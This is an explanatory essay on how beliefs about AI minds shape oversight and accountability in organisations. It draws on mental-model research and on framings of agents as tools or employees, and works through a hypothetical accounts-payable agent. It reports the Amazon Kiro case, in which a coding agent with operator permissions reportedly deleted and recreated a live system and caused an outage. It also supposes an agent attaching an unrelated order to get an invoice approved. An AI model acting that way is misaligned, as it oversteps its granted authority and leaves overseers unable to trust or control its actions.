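# How Beliefs About AI Minds Shape Oversight and Responsibility in Organisations

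## Mental models, perceived minds and human oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, chooses steps towards it and carries them out through software such as e-mail, databases and accounting systems. An organisation that deploys one has to decide who checks its work, what it may do alone and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Law and technology determine part of this, but much of the rest depends on what the people around the system believe it is. A manager who thinks of an agent as an elaborate spreadsheet has different reasons for checking its output than one who thinks of it as a junior colleague, or as something that might be working against the firm. Psychologists call such a picture a mental model, and people use it to predict what a system will do and decide how to deal with it.

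### What a mental model is

The idea of mental models goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, a later account of the theory, Craik held that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that people can anticipate outcomes before acting. A model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts that looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

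In *Mental models and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird (2010) describes how people who look at a scene or hear a description build a separate mental model for each distinct possibility. Each model has, as far as possible, the same structure as what it represents. For example, if people are told that A, B and C stand in a row from left to right, with D in front of A and E in front of C, they can work out that D is left of E from the layout they have built. This method is efficient, but people struggle with more than three models at once and prefer to think about just one.

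People tend to stop looking for counterexamples once they have reached a believable conclusion. Johnson-Laird describes an experiment in which participants learned that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets were wine-drinkers. Most inferred that some of the Frenchmen were wine-drinkers, which does not follow. When "Italians" replaced "wine-drinkers", very few made the same mistake, because the absurd conclusion led them to search for a counterexample. People who review machine output at work are presumably open to the same error, because a plausible draft does not prompt them to look further.

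Machines were the special interest of Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), who separated the system itself, *t*, from two descriptions of it. The conceptual model, *C(t)*, is the accurate and complete account that a designer or teacher would give. The mental model, *M(t)*, is what the user actually carries around, and it is usually incomplete, unstable and muddled up with memories of similar devices. Norman watched experienced users work through arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. They pressed CLEAR several times over, even on machines that did not need clearing at all, and one woman refused to use the memory for fear of wiping it. They knew that some of this was superstition. But the habit cost little and worked on every calculator they owned, and Norman thought it a sensible simplification. A mental model can therefore be wrong about the mechanism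 and still produce adequately careful behaviour. (Researchers face a further difficulty, which Norman writes as *C(M(t))*: they never see a user's model, only their own reconstruction of it from what the user says and does.)

Mental models also differ in how much of a system's mechanism they include. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which add a detailed understanding of how and why it works. For example, a novice with a functional model may believe that a computer remembers typed text only after someone presses "save". The novice can then correctly predict that switching it off too early will lose the work, without knowing what memory or a disk is. Structural knowledge should help when a system misbehaves. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues,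 2026) cites research on adaptive cruise control in which drivers who understood the system's operating logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only the controls, though the paper's own experiment with an AI writing assistant complicates that conclusion.

### How an organisation comes to share one

*Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993; published as a journal article in 1994) explains how whole departments come to act on mental models that individuals hold. A technological frame is the set of assumptions, expectations and knowledge that members of an organisation use to understand a technology, including why the firm bought it and what using it will involve from day to day. Each person holds their own frame, but a group shares one when the core elements overlap. This overlap comes from professional training, working closely together and talking things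 through. Managers, technical staff and users have different training and different colleagues, so each group is likely to develop its own frame. Orlikowski and Gash call frames congruent when they agree on the main points, and expect conflict and difficulty where the frames diverge.

The evidence comes from a consulting firm with more than 10,000 employees, given the name Alpha in the study. Alpha had bought Lotus Notes, an early program for e-mail, discussion and shared databases, for all its consultants. One of the two researchers followed its introduction in a single office over five months in 1991 and conducted more than ninety interviews. The chief information officer had decided within an hour that Notes was "a breakthrough product, a revolution". He had it distributed to thousands of desks with no pilot and little training, because he expected smart people to work out how to use it.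 The consultants did not see Notes the way he did. One asked whether it was a new version of Lotus's spreadsheet program, and another called it "big email". Once they had it, they used it mostly for e-mail.

The two groups also disagreed about control. The technical staff thought Notes raised no new confidentiality problem and left security to the local users, whom they trusted. The senior consultants who used Notes worried about who could read client data and doubted that any restriction would hold.

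The case does not prove that frames caused the disappointing results. Alpha rewarded chargeable hours, and a manager who had just worked 600 hours of overtime would have had no time to explore Notes however it was described. But the case is good evidence that two groups in one firm can use the same software and form incompatible ideas of what needs guarding. Orlikowski and Gash add that early interpretations quickly become routine and are hard to change, which gives some weight to what an organisation tells its staff about a new system in the first weeks.

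People can frame AI in more ways than they could frame groupware. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the standing disputes they identify is over what an AI system is, with views ranging from conventional software to a humanlike co-worker or companion. Their interviewees also used frames to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society, so a frame includes a view about blame as well as helping people predict what a system will do.

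### Perceived minds

People wonder whether AI systems have minds, a question that Lotus Notes did not raise at Alpha. Research on mind perception studies how people answer it. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked people to judge the mental capacities of 13 characters. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007), these included seven living humans, among them a fetus and the respondent, along with a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot.

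The judgements fell along two dimensions. Theriault and Young (2014) describe agency as the capacity for purposeful, goal-directed action, and experience as the capacity for sensations and feelings such as pain and pleasure. A robot can seem able to form complex goals but hardly able to suffer, while a baby can seem the reverse. The two dimensions also have different moral consequences. Bower reported in *Two dimensions of mind perception* that participants thought characters high in agency deserved punishment for a misdeed, but most wanted to spare characters high in experience from harm.

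Anthropomorphism is the wider habit of attributing human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. It usually implies some degree of belief that the thing has those traits. But a person can also talk about a machine's goals purely for convenience, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of prediction on this. He distinguished three stances that a person may take towards a thing, all of which can be illustrated with an alarm clock.

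An owner who takes the physical stance predicts what an alarm clock will do from its present state and the laws of nature, for example by working out how far a spring at a given tension will turn the gears in an hour. This works in principle for anything, though Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a set of notes on Dennett, points out that the task would be enormous for a computer playing chess. An owner who takes the design stance ignores the gears and assumes the clock will do what its maker built it to do, so an alarm set for seven will ring at seven unless something is broken. An owner who takes the intentional stance treats the clock as having beliefs and goals, and reasons that it wants to ring at seven and thinks it is six, so it will stay quiet for another hour.

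The intentional stance adds nothing to the design stance when predicting a clock, but it can be the only practical way to predict a chess program. An opponent does well to assume that the program wants to win and will see the strong move, whether or not it really wants anything. Dennett holds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for explaining and predicting it. Theriault and Young note that perceived agency corresponds roughly to what the intentional stance attributes to a thing. The stance does not require attributing experience, so a person can take it towards a machine without supposing that the machine feels anything.

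### Belief in autonomy and belief in feeling

Fiction and news stories often portray machines that begin to act for themselves as also beginning to feel. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate autonomy, the capacity to self-govern, from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. These concepts are closely related to agency and experience. Three pilot studies with 374 US adults examined what laypeople mean by the two words. Participants connected autonomy with independence, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, awareness and consciousness. They associated free will with both, an early sign that the two concepts would be hard to separate completely.

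Four experiments followed, with 2,702 US adults. Participants read short written descriptions of Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and looks up information. The autonomous Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, and stops its calculations to read about wind. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the same breeze. Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256) only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 (741 and 1,451) varied both independently, so Corion could be autonomous without being sentient, or the reverse. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime. They rated Corion's mind and gave their views on AI in general.

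The table gives the effect sizes. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means in standard deviations. Partial eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation that one factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Outcome | Autonomy, Exp. 1 (*d*) | Sentience, Exp. 2 (*d*) | Autonomy, Exp. 3 / 4 (η²) | Sentience, Exp. 3 / 4 (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (Corion) | 1.47 | 2.14 | .14 / .11 | .61 / .49 |
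| Moral treatment of AI | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) | .01 / .02 | .04 / .02 |
| Fairness owed to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 | .01 (not significant) / .01 | .02 / .02 |
| Perceived harm from AI | 0.28 | 0.32 | .01 / .003 | no effect / no effect |
| Support for banning advanced AI | no effect | 0.30 | no effect / no effect | .01 (lower support) / no effect |

Sentience did far more than autonomy to make Corion seem to have a mind. Autonomy, however, raised the perceived threat of harm in all three experiments that varied it. The effect was small, explaining about a third of one per cent of the variation in the largest experiment. Sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, where participants read nothing about autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that these participants may have assumed that a sentient machine was also autonomous, and reacted to that. Averaged over all 42 effects,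 sentience had the larger influence (*d* = 0.90, against 0.70 for autonomy).

Beliefs about an AI's autonomy and its sentience are separable, but they influence each other, and the extent seems to depend on how much people are left to guess. When participants read only that Corion was autonomous, their ratings of its sentience rose by 1.30 standard deviations. When they also read an explicit statement of whether it could feel, autonomy explained just 2 per cent of the variation in perceived sentience, which converts to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. An organisation that describes an agent only as "autonomous" may therefore lead its staff to infer that it can also feel.

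These experiments did not measure oversight. The participants had no work of Corion's to check, and the threat questions concerned matters like harm to future generations. A story about an unfair boss is also likely to stir some sympathy by itself. The experiments do show that "humanlike" is too coarse a description of how people see an AI system. A manager may think an agent makes plans but has no feelings, and the plans are mostly what matters when deciding what it may do alone.

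### Oversight, escalation and accountability

Oversight is the work people do to limit, monitor, check, correct and stop an AI system. Rismani and colleagues, with the EU's AI Act in mind, describe it as a user's ability to notice, question and intervene when outputs may be inappropriate or harmful. They also draw on system safety research for the related idea of user control, which is the ability to deliberately influence or override a system. A person can have either ability without the other, since some reviewers notice errors but have no way to stop the process, and others could stop it but never notice the errors.

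Escalation means passing work to another person for further review. It may be a sign of diligence, but it may also be a way to avoid checking the work oneself. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers review work differently when it comes from an "AI employee". They advise firms to set review standards that keep escalation from replacing personal effort.

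Wiles and colleagues also distinguish perceived accountability, meaning whom people regard as answerable for an outcome, from enforceable accountability, meaning whom somebody can in fact sanction, sue or make pay. With human staff the two usually roughly match, because a firm can discipline, retrain or reassign the person it blames. It can do nothing comparable to software. One manager told the researchers that nobody would dock an AI's bonus over a mistake, and added, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Wiles and colleagues call the resulting gap an accountability wedge, in which people come to see the system as responsible while any real consequences still fall on humans and the organisation.

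### The invoice agent

Wiles and colleagues illustrate their argument with an accounts-payable agent in the finance department of a mid-sized firm. They give it a name, a job title and monthly performance reviews. These details already imply a view of what the agent is.

When an invoice arrives, the agent reads the vendor's name, the amount and the due date. It matches the invoice to a purchase order in the firm's system and drafts a short approval memo that summarises any discrepancy, such as a missing order number, a price that does not match or an unusual quantity. For routine cases, it adds links to the supporting documents and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold. Without human involvement, it may send the file to whoever is responsible for the budget, ask the submitter for missing documents, or schedule the invoice for the next payment run. It cannot make payments itself; a manager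 must release each one.

How the manager understands a release will depend on which of four views of the agent prevails in the firm. On the first, the agent is a tool, so the memo is the firm's own work, done with software, and people answer for all of it. On the second, the firm manages the agent much like an employee, with a defined role, limited authority and a supervisor who reviews its performance. On the third, a more suspicious view borrowed from security, the agent is an insider with legitimate access that may be pursuing the wrong goal, so the firm needs controls that hold even if it is. On the fourth, the underlying system is a language model that has learned to produce text by predicting it, and the assistant the manager deals with is a persona, a character that the model has learned to simulate.

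## The view that AI is a tool and people answer for all of it

On the tool view, when a manager releases a payment that an AI agent helped prepare, the manager has paid the invoice, and the agent contributed much as a calculator contributes to a tax return. However, a commentary in Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in which 76% of executives viewed agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. Defenders of the tool view are therefore arguing against a common way of talking about AI, and much of their case is that talking this way does harm.

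### Nobody can punish software

The simplest argument is that a firm can sanction its staff but not software, as Wiles and colleagues noted. In an interview for *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp, a managing director at BCG who studied "AI employees" with Wiles and Hsu, concluded from this that "some human person has to be responsible for that process." He also said that AI has no performance reviews. The imaginary firm with the invoice agent does review its agent's performance, but a bad review has no consequences for the agent.

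A post on the Aspen Institute's site makes the same point against declaring robots persons in order to tax them. According to the post, this would "dump responsibility into a pit that you cannot sue or punish".

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", not people you own. Bryson argues that the ordinary rule for tools should apply to all robots, including digital assistants that listen and talk. If a tool causes damage, the operator is normally at fault, but can sue the manufacturer if it built the tool badly. One of Bryson's examples is an unstaffed railway station. It works well until a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved a salary, but it now answers only for the service a machine can provide, which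 is less than a reasonable person could do. A finance department that leaves an agent to deal with its suppliers could easily lower its own service in the same way without noticing.

*Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay by Ben Shneiderman in *Issues in Science and Technology*, holds that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, "because they, not the machines, are responsible." Shneiderman, who works on human-computer interaction, therefore favours systems that show users what is happening and let them choose each action, and expects future technologies to be "supertools" more often than teammates. In 1997 Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that would take the initiative on a user's behalf.

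Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this view to language models in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They also think that seeing a model as humanlike tempts people to leave safety decisions to it, and so to put safeguards in the wrong place. A model asked to write a persuasive e-mail cannot tell whether the e-mail is for marketing or for fraud. It could judge better if it had far more information about the user, but that access would create its own security risk. They would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in e-mail filters and access controls. For the invoice agent, this would mean relying less on the agent to spot a dishonest supplier and more on an independent check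 of the supplier's bank details.

### The words in a policy

On this view, sanctions are the reason people must answer for AI, but the language used to describe AI can lead a firm or a legislature to overlook those people. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) takes the phrase "AI makes a decision" as its main example. The phrase combines two events, a system producing an output and a person or institution using it. It also leaves out the people who chose the training data, the objective, the threshold and the setting.

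Brookings recommends that statutes use operational verbs for systems, such as detect, classify, score and rank, and keep "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. Statutes should also name the parties involved. For example, a rule can state which contractor runs a face-matching algorithm, who developed it, on what data and with what thresholds, instead of stating that AI verifies identity. Precise wording helps with buying software as well as with assigning blame. A supplier can test a system against a specification that sets image conditions and an error tolerance, but not against one that only asks for the system to "see an apple".

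Shneiderman has proposed a similar edit for chatbots. FlowingData quotes a New York Times article in which he objects to ChatGPT apologising in the first person for refusing a request. He suggests replacing this wording with a statement that OpenAI designed the model to refuse.

The Brookings rule would remove "the agent decides which invoices to pay" from the policy on the invoice agent. The policy would instead record that the finance department uses a named supplier's model to match invoices to orders, that the model recommends approval under listed conditions, and that a manager decides. The rule works even when no person reviews the invoice. If the agent puts a routine invoice into the next payment run, the department has already made the relevant decision by choosing when the agent's output would take effect.

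Brookings points out that technology firms have a commercial motive to market products as intelligent or agentic, and that responsibility looks more ambiguous if a system "decided" than if a company deployed a model with known limits. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) raises a similar worry from sociology. It argues that people settle who or what counts as an agent through social interaction, rather than agency being a property inside an individual, and that the answer is tied to who must account for what happened. Persuading the public that a model is "agentic" can therefore move blame from the company to the model.

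How much wording matters in law is harder to say. The research that Brookings cites on trust mostly concerns products with realistic voices, names and personalities, and someone reading a statute is in a different position. Brookings also acknowledges that many US state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor, which leaves the verb less room to mislead. An internal policy may be more exposed, since staff often have only a paragraph and an organisation chart to go on. (Experiments on how wording affects blame come later.)

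### Minds, descriptions and responsibility

Writers who call AI a tool often treat three separate claims as one: AI has no mind, people should not describe it as if it had one, and people should carry all the responsibility for what it does. Brookings states that AI systems lack intent, physical consciousness and understanding, then recommends better wording and clearer duties. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that AI is a tool under human control because machines currently lack the forethought, intention, self-regulation and self-reflection that agents have.

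A person can hold any of these claims without the others. Someone who believes that a machine has no mind can still take Dennett's intentional stance and describe it as having goals. Someone who suspects that the invoice agent has a mind could still want plain operational verbs in the contract, because a supplier can test the agent's error rate but not whether it "understands invoices".

Holding people responsible for AI does not require banning humanlike descriptions of it. Kropp advises firms that name their AI systems or put them on organisation charts to expect staff to behave differently and to manage the change, but does not tell them to stop. A later section examines an experiment from which Kropp, Bedard and colleagues report that humanising AI can shift accountability away from individuals. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, goes further than Kropp and recommends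 treating agents less like new technology and more like employees. Fuller drops the description of AI as a tool but agrees with the tool view that humans remain responsible for oversight and risk.

The claim about responsibility does not depend on the claim about minds either. Bryson likens blaming a robot to blaming privates, as "bad apples", for US soldiers' abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The privates had minds, and Bryson allows that some may have been culpable, but ultimate responsibility still lay with the chain of command that created the environment they worked in. If superiors answer for subordinates who can think, a firm cannot escape responsibility for its agent by showing that the agent can think.

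The comparison shows that superiors answer for what their subordinates do, but not that they carry *all* the responsibility, since the privates kept some of theirs. To show that people answer for everything an AI does, the tool view has to return to sanctions. A soldier can go to prison, but the invoice agent has nothing to lose. Whether something can be sanctioned is a separate matter from whether it has a mind. A court can fine a company, which has no feelings, because the company owns things. Even if the invoice agent were proved conscious, it would still have no money, and the manager would still release the payment.

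A firm can therefore decide who is responsible for the agent without first deciding what the agent is. This might not hold for every conceivable machine. If a machine could suffer from a penalty, or own property and lose it, we would have to ask again whether people should bear all the responsibility. Bryson responds that builders have a duty not to make robots to which their owners would owe obligations. Human responsibility then depends partly on what people choose to build.

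### The arrangement for the invoice agent

A firm that took the tool view seriously would start by naming an owner, a person in finance who answers for how the agent is set up and has the authority to switch it off. Naming "the AI team" would not be enough, because there has to be a specific person to ask. The supplier remains responsible for defects, as the maker of any tool is.

The owner would then run acceptance tests, which the agent must pass before it handles live invoices. These might use several hundred old invoices whose correct treatment the department knows, including duplicates and some with missing order numbers or altered prices. The tests would need to measure reliability as well as average accuracy, because an agent might get 97 invoices in 100 right and still give a different recommendation when the same invoice arrives a second time. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes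 a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring the two separately because reliability has lagged behind accuracy.

Test results also go out of date. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an agent's risk profile shifts when its underlying model, tools, credentials or environment change. The supplier might update the model without anyone in finance changing a setting, so the owner needs advance notice of updates and a rule for retesting. Banks in the United States cannot simply take such a rule from their regulators' April 2026 model risk guidance, which excludes generative and agentic AI.

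Only the owner may change the agent's permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a system has access only to what its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read supplier records but does not need to edit a supplier's bank details. They also recommend making actions reversible and using circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a preset limit. The manager should be able to remove an invoice from the payment run at any time before release, and the agent should stop scheduling payments if the day's total passes a set sum.

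Finally, the firm would hold a manager who releases a payment responsible for the approval memo as if they had written it, including anything it leaves out. The manager could not offer "the agent missed it" as an excuse. This rule follows fairly directly from Shneiderman's position that people who rely on automation are responsible for the outcome, and it is familiar from offices where a partner signs a letter that a junior drafted.

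It also puts a heavy burden on the manager. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a person must approve every action, the gains from automation largely disappear, and either the approver tends to start approving without checking or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. A manager who receives 300 memos a day will be their author in name only. The firm may do better to reserve full authorship for large or unusual invoices, let the manager release routine ones in batches, and make the owner answer for those through regular audits of a sample. This requires records. Shneiderman proposes fitting AI systems with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses. The firm can use a log of what the agent read and did to tell a careless release from a bad setting or a defective model.

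### Discretion

The main objection is that an AI agent can take steps no person chose, whereas a spreadsheet applies formulas that somebody wrote. Margaryan quotes the historian Yuval Harari, who says that AI is an agent and not a tool because it can "make decisions and invent new ideas by itself". The difficulty arises even if one doesn't go as far as Harari. For example, if an invoice arrives without an order number, the agent might search the system, find an old order for a similar amount, attach it and recommend approval. The department gave the agent a goal and some permissions, but nobody chose or even considered attaching that order.

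In December 2025, an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes by itself, and that the outage lasted 13 hours. The company's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and Amazon made peer review mandatory only afterwards. Amazon disputed this account. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action.

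Amazon gives the tool view's standard reply to the objection, which is that discretion people hand to software remains their choice. Bryson accepts that an autonomous robot has its own decision mechanisms, but adds that people design those mechanisms and choose the robot's motivations. Freedom to Tinker's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats* likewise attributes "full authorship" of robots' goals to humans. In the invoice case, the department could have told the agent to flag every missing order number and leave the file alone. It instead let the agent search for a match, presumably to save time, and should answer for what followed.

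This view seems right about who must answer for what an AI does, but "full authorship" is an odd description of language models, whose developers often learn how they behave by testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers had evidently not expected anyone to have. A department that buys such a model has authored even less of its behaviour. It has accepted a range of possible actions, some of which it could not have described beforehand. That may be a good reason to make the department pay for the damage, but it is a weaker reason to blame it as though it had chosen the particular act.

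The reply can also put responsibility on the wrong person. "People answer for all of it" easily becomes "the user answers for all of it", and the user is often the most junior person involved. If the Financial Times account is correct, someone at Amazon had decided that an agent with an operator's permissions needed no second reviewer, and "user error" does not describe that decision well. Bryson's argument about the chain of command applies here too. Amazon came closer to that argument in March 2026, when it spoke to reporters about a separate set of incidents. It again denied that AI was the cause, but conceded that its own systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have (Fortune, 2026).

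Lastly, an investigator can blame almost any accident on overly broad permissions, because an agent can do harm only where somebody has given it access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to avoid granting too much access by requiring a system to work reliably on minor tasks before they trust it with anything consequential, though the reported absence of peer review at Amazon suggests that some do not wait. Even a careful owner has to predict what the agent will do with each permission, and calling the agent a tool does not provide that prediction. Before allowing the invoice agent to search for missing order numbers, the owner needs to know how often it will attach the wrong one, and whether it does so more often when a supplier is pressing for payment.

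## The view that an AI agent should be managed like an employee

Supporters of the employee view would manage AI agents much as firms manage new staff. Firms have always given discretion to people whose actions they cannot predict. A finance director doesn't know how a new clerk will handle an invoice with no order number, so the firm gives the clerk a job description, a spending limit and a supervisor, checks the clerk's work, and allows more freedom as the clerk's record improves. An AI agent's behaviour is also hard to predict, and a firm can also learn about it by watching.

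### Job descriptions, supervisors and employee numbers

Wiles and colleagues define an "AI employee" as an AI agent to which an organisation has given a standard role, such as access to certain data, a set of tasks or some authority to act. It often uses the same software as an agent that a person operates directly, and differs only in its position in the firm. A senior executive at a logistics company told the researchers that the company's agent has a job description, a clear role and performance targets, "just like anyone else".

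BNY, the oldest bank in the United States, has described its version in the most detail. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) describes a digital employee as a bundle of agents with its own login and e-mail address. Robin Vince, the chief executive, said that this lets it "essentially operate as a human would inside the environment." BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* (2025) states that each one has a supervisor. Picker and Shah's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026) reports that the bank had 134 of them. None had a name, and some were doing jobs that people had done the year before. One manager, Rachel Lewis, oversaw nine of them as well as thousands of people. A Microsoft case study adds that each has an avatar and an employee number in the corporate directory.

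Lewis's team built the bank's first digital employee for payments, which does one narrow task. It reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. According to Microsoft, a check that used to take five or six minutes now takes under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. However, Microsoft sells cloud services and AI software to BNY, and its case study does not include the error rate of the corrections.

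Supervisors at BNY follow a live dashboard of volumes, processing times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. The bank is also developing what it calls a Digital Employee Agency, a formal process for deciding whether work needs an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. The agency would also handle onboarding and scorecards, and retire a digital employee when a better version arrived.

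Major US banks are also giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management, according to Almazora (2026) in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes how DBS, a Singaporean bank, turned the know-how of its best bankers into software. The most extreme example, which Krass describes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, is HurumoAI, a company founded by the journalist Evan Ratliff. Ratliff is the only human there, and the other two cofounders are AI agents called Kyle Law and Megan Flores. HurumoAI is partly a joke, and its only product is an app that promises to automate procrastination.

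### How common the practice is

Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. These are percentages of respondents, not of firms. The respondents came from a professional expert network, and about 60% had graduate degrees. Agents appeared on charts most often in large firms and in technology and financial services, so the rate across all employers is probably lower.

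Newer reports track the spread of agents but not where they sit on the organisation chart. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) counts 15 times as many active agents in the company's office software as a year earlier. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people, the share reporting agents integrated into workflows had more than doubled in a year, and 47% said their roles had shifted toward managing and directing AI. Half of the regular AI users who had heard of agents said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI. Many firms seem to be making people supervisors of AI before working out what the job involves.

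### The case for the view

The tool view leaves a firm responsible for whatever its agent does with its permissions, but does not help much in deciding which permissions to grant. Under the employee view, the firm grants a few, watches what happens and then decides whether to grant more. Firms already do this with staff without needing a theory of how an employee's brain works.

In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) found that people commonly treat an agent as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. Someone who treats it as an intern explains the context, inspects the work closely and gradually expands its duties. Someone who treats it as a service provider sets the outcome, the limits and the cases that must go to a person, and leaves the method to the agent. Ferrazzi and Smith think people should sometimes treat the same agent differently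 on different tasks. For example, a company might treat an invoice agent as a service provider for the monthly electricity bill, which it handles reliably, and as an intern for anything in a foreign currency.

Giving an agent its own identity also has a practical advantage. If the invoice agent logs in under a manager's name, the firm's records will show the agent's actions as the manager's. If the agent has its own account, the firm can apply its existing access controls and audit logs to it. BNY confines each agent to a narrow team so that it cannot access too much information, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*.

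The obvious worry is that an "employee" will end up carrying the blame. The view does not require this. Leigh-Ann Russell, BNY's chief information officer, told Ferrazzi and Smith that "accountability always remains with our people." Bryson's point about the chain of command also works in the employee view's favour here, since a superior can answer for subordinates who use their own judgement. Supporters can therefore agree with the tool view about who is responsible and disagree only about how to supervise. (Whether staff still feel responsible once an agent has a job title is a separate question, and a later section covers the evidence.)

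BNY is weaker support for the employee view than its vocabulary suggests. Russell also said that the bank monitors digital employees with the rigour it expects "across our technology estate", a phrase that refers to computer systems rather than staff. A defender of the tool view would also have asked for the safeguards that seem to matter most in the payments case, a narrow task and a human check. Sam Ransbotham, who co-wrote the MIT Sloan and BCG study of executives, argues in BCG (2025) that agentic AI is both tool and teammate. On that account, a firm needs its methods for managing both assets and people. The employee view adds a fairly specific requirement, a named supervisor who judges the agent's record over time and can widen or narrow its authority.

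### Disagreeing with an agent

Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that when a supervisor thinks an agent is wrong, what happens next depends on the supervisor's mental model.

People who see the AI as an advanced tool treat the disagreement as a technical one, about which evidence counts and how much. Matthews and colleagues illustrate this with the Brunswik Lens Model, which represents a judgement as a weighted sum of cues. For an invoice, it might look like this:

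judged risk = *w*₁ × (missing order number) + *w*₂ × (price mismatch) + *w*₃ × (new bank details)

The weights show how much a judge relies on each cue, and the researcher compares them with how well each cue predicts the outcome. Suppose the manager worries most about new bank details and the agent gives more weight to price mismatches. They can settle this by checking which cue was present in past invoices that proved fraudulent.

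People who see the AI as a teammate are more likely to ask why it disagrees with them. They may see the disagreement as the agent being unhelpful or taking over a decision that belongs to someone else. A manager who has promised a supplier prompt payment could take the agent's "hold" on the payment as a challenge to their authority. Resolving such a conflict takes dialogue and depends on whether the person believes the system means well and is competent.

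People can misjudge an AI agent whether they think of it as a tool or as a teammate. Users often expect a tool to be nearly perfect, so a few errors can ruin their trust in it. Research on older automation suggests that operators commonly ignore a machine when they disagree with it, even when it is right. People who think of the agent as a teammate may dislike working with it, or may like it so much that they accept whatever it recommends.

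Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary, and there is little evidence yet on humanlike conflicts with AI. In their research, participants judged whether a figure was a security threat, using cues they could see and cues that a human or AI partner reported. Participants combined the two fairly rationally, but gave some reported cues, such as signs of aggression, less weight than visible ones. This does not show whether thinking of an AI as a teammate leads to better or worse decisions. They suggest that the tool model may resolve technical disputes more effectively, and most disputes about invoices are technical. A firm could therefore sensibly manage its agent like an employee but use the tool model when it disagrees with the agent.

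### Keeping the right to approve and losing control

Wiles and colleagues use a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) to explain how a supervisor can be formally in charge of a decision without controlling it. Formal authority is the right to approve a decision, while real authority is effective control over it, which comes from having the information and taking the initiative.

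The manager who releases payments has formal authority over every invoice, but the agent finds the purchase order, chooses which discrepancies to mention and recommends what to do. A manager who reads only the agent's memo can refuse to pay, but will see a reason to refuse only if the agent has included one. If the manager examines the documents for one invoice in ten and follows the agent's recommendation on the rest, the agent decides nine payments out of ten, although the manager has approved all ten. The approval record would look the same if the manager had checked every invoice.

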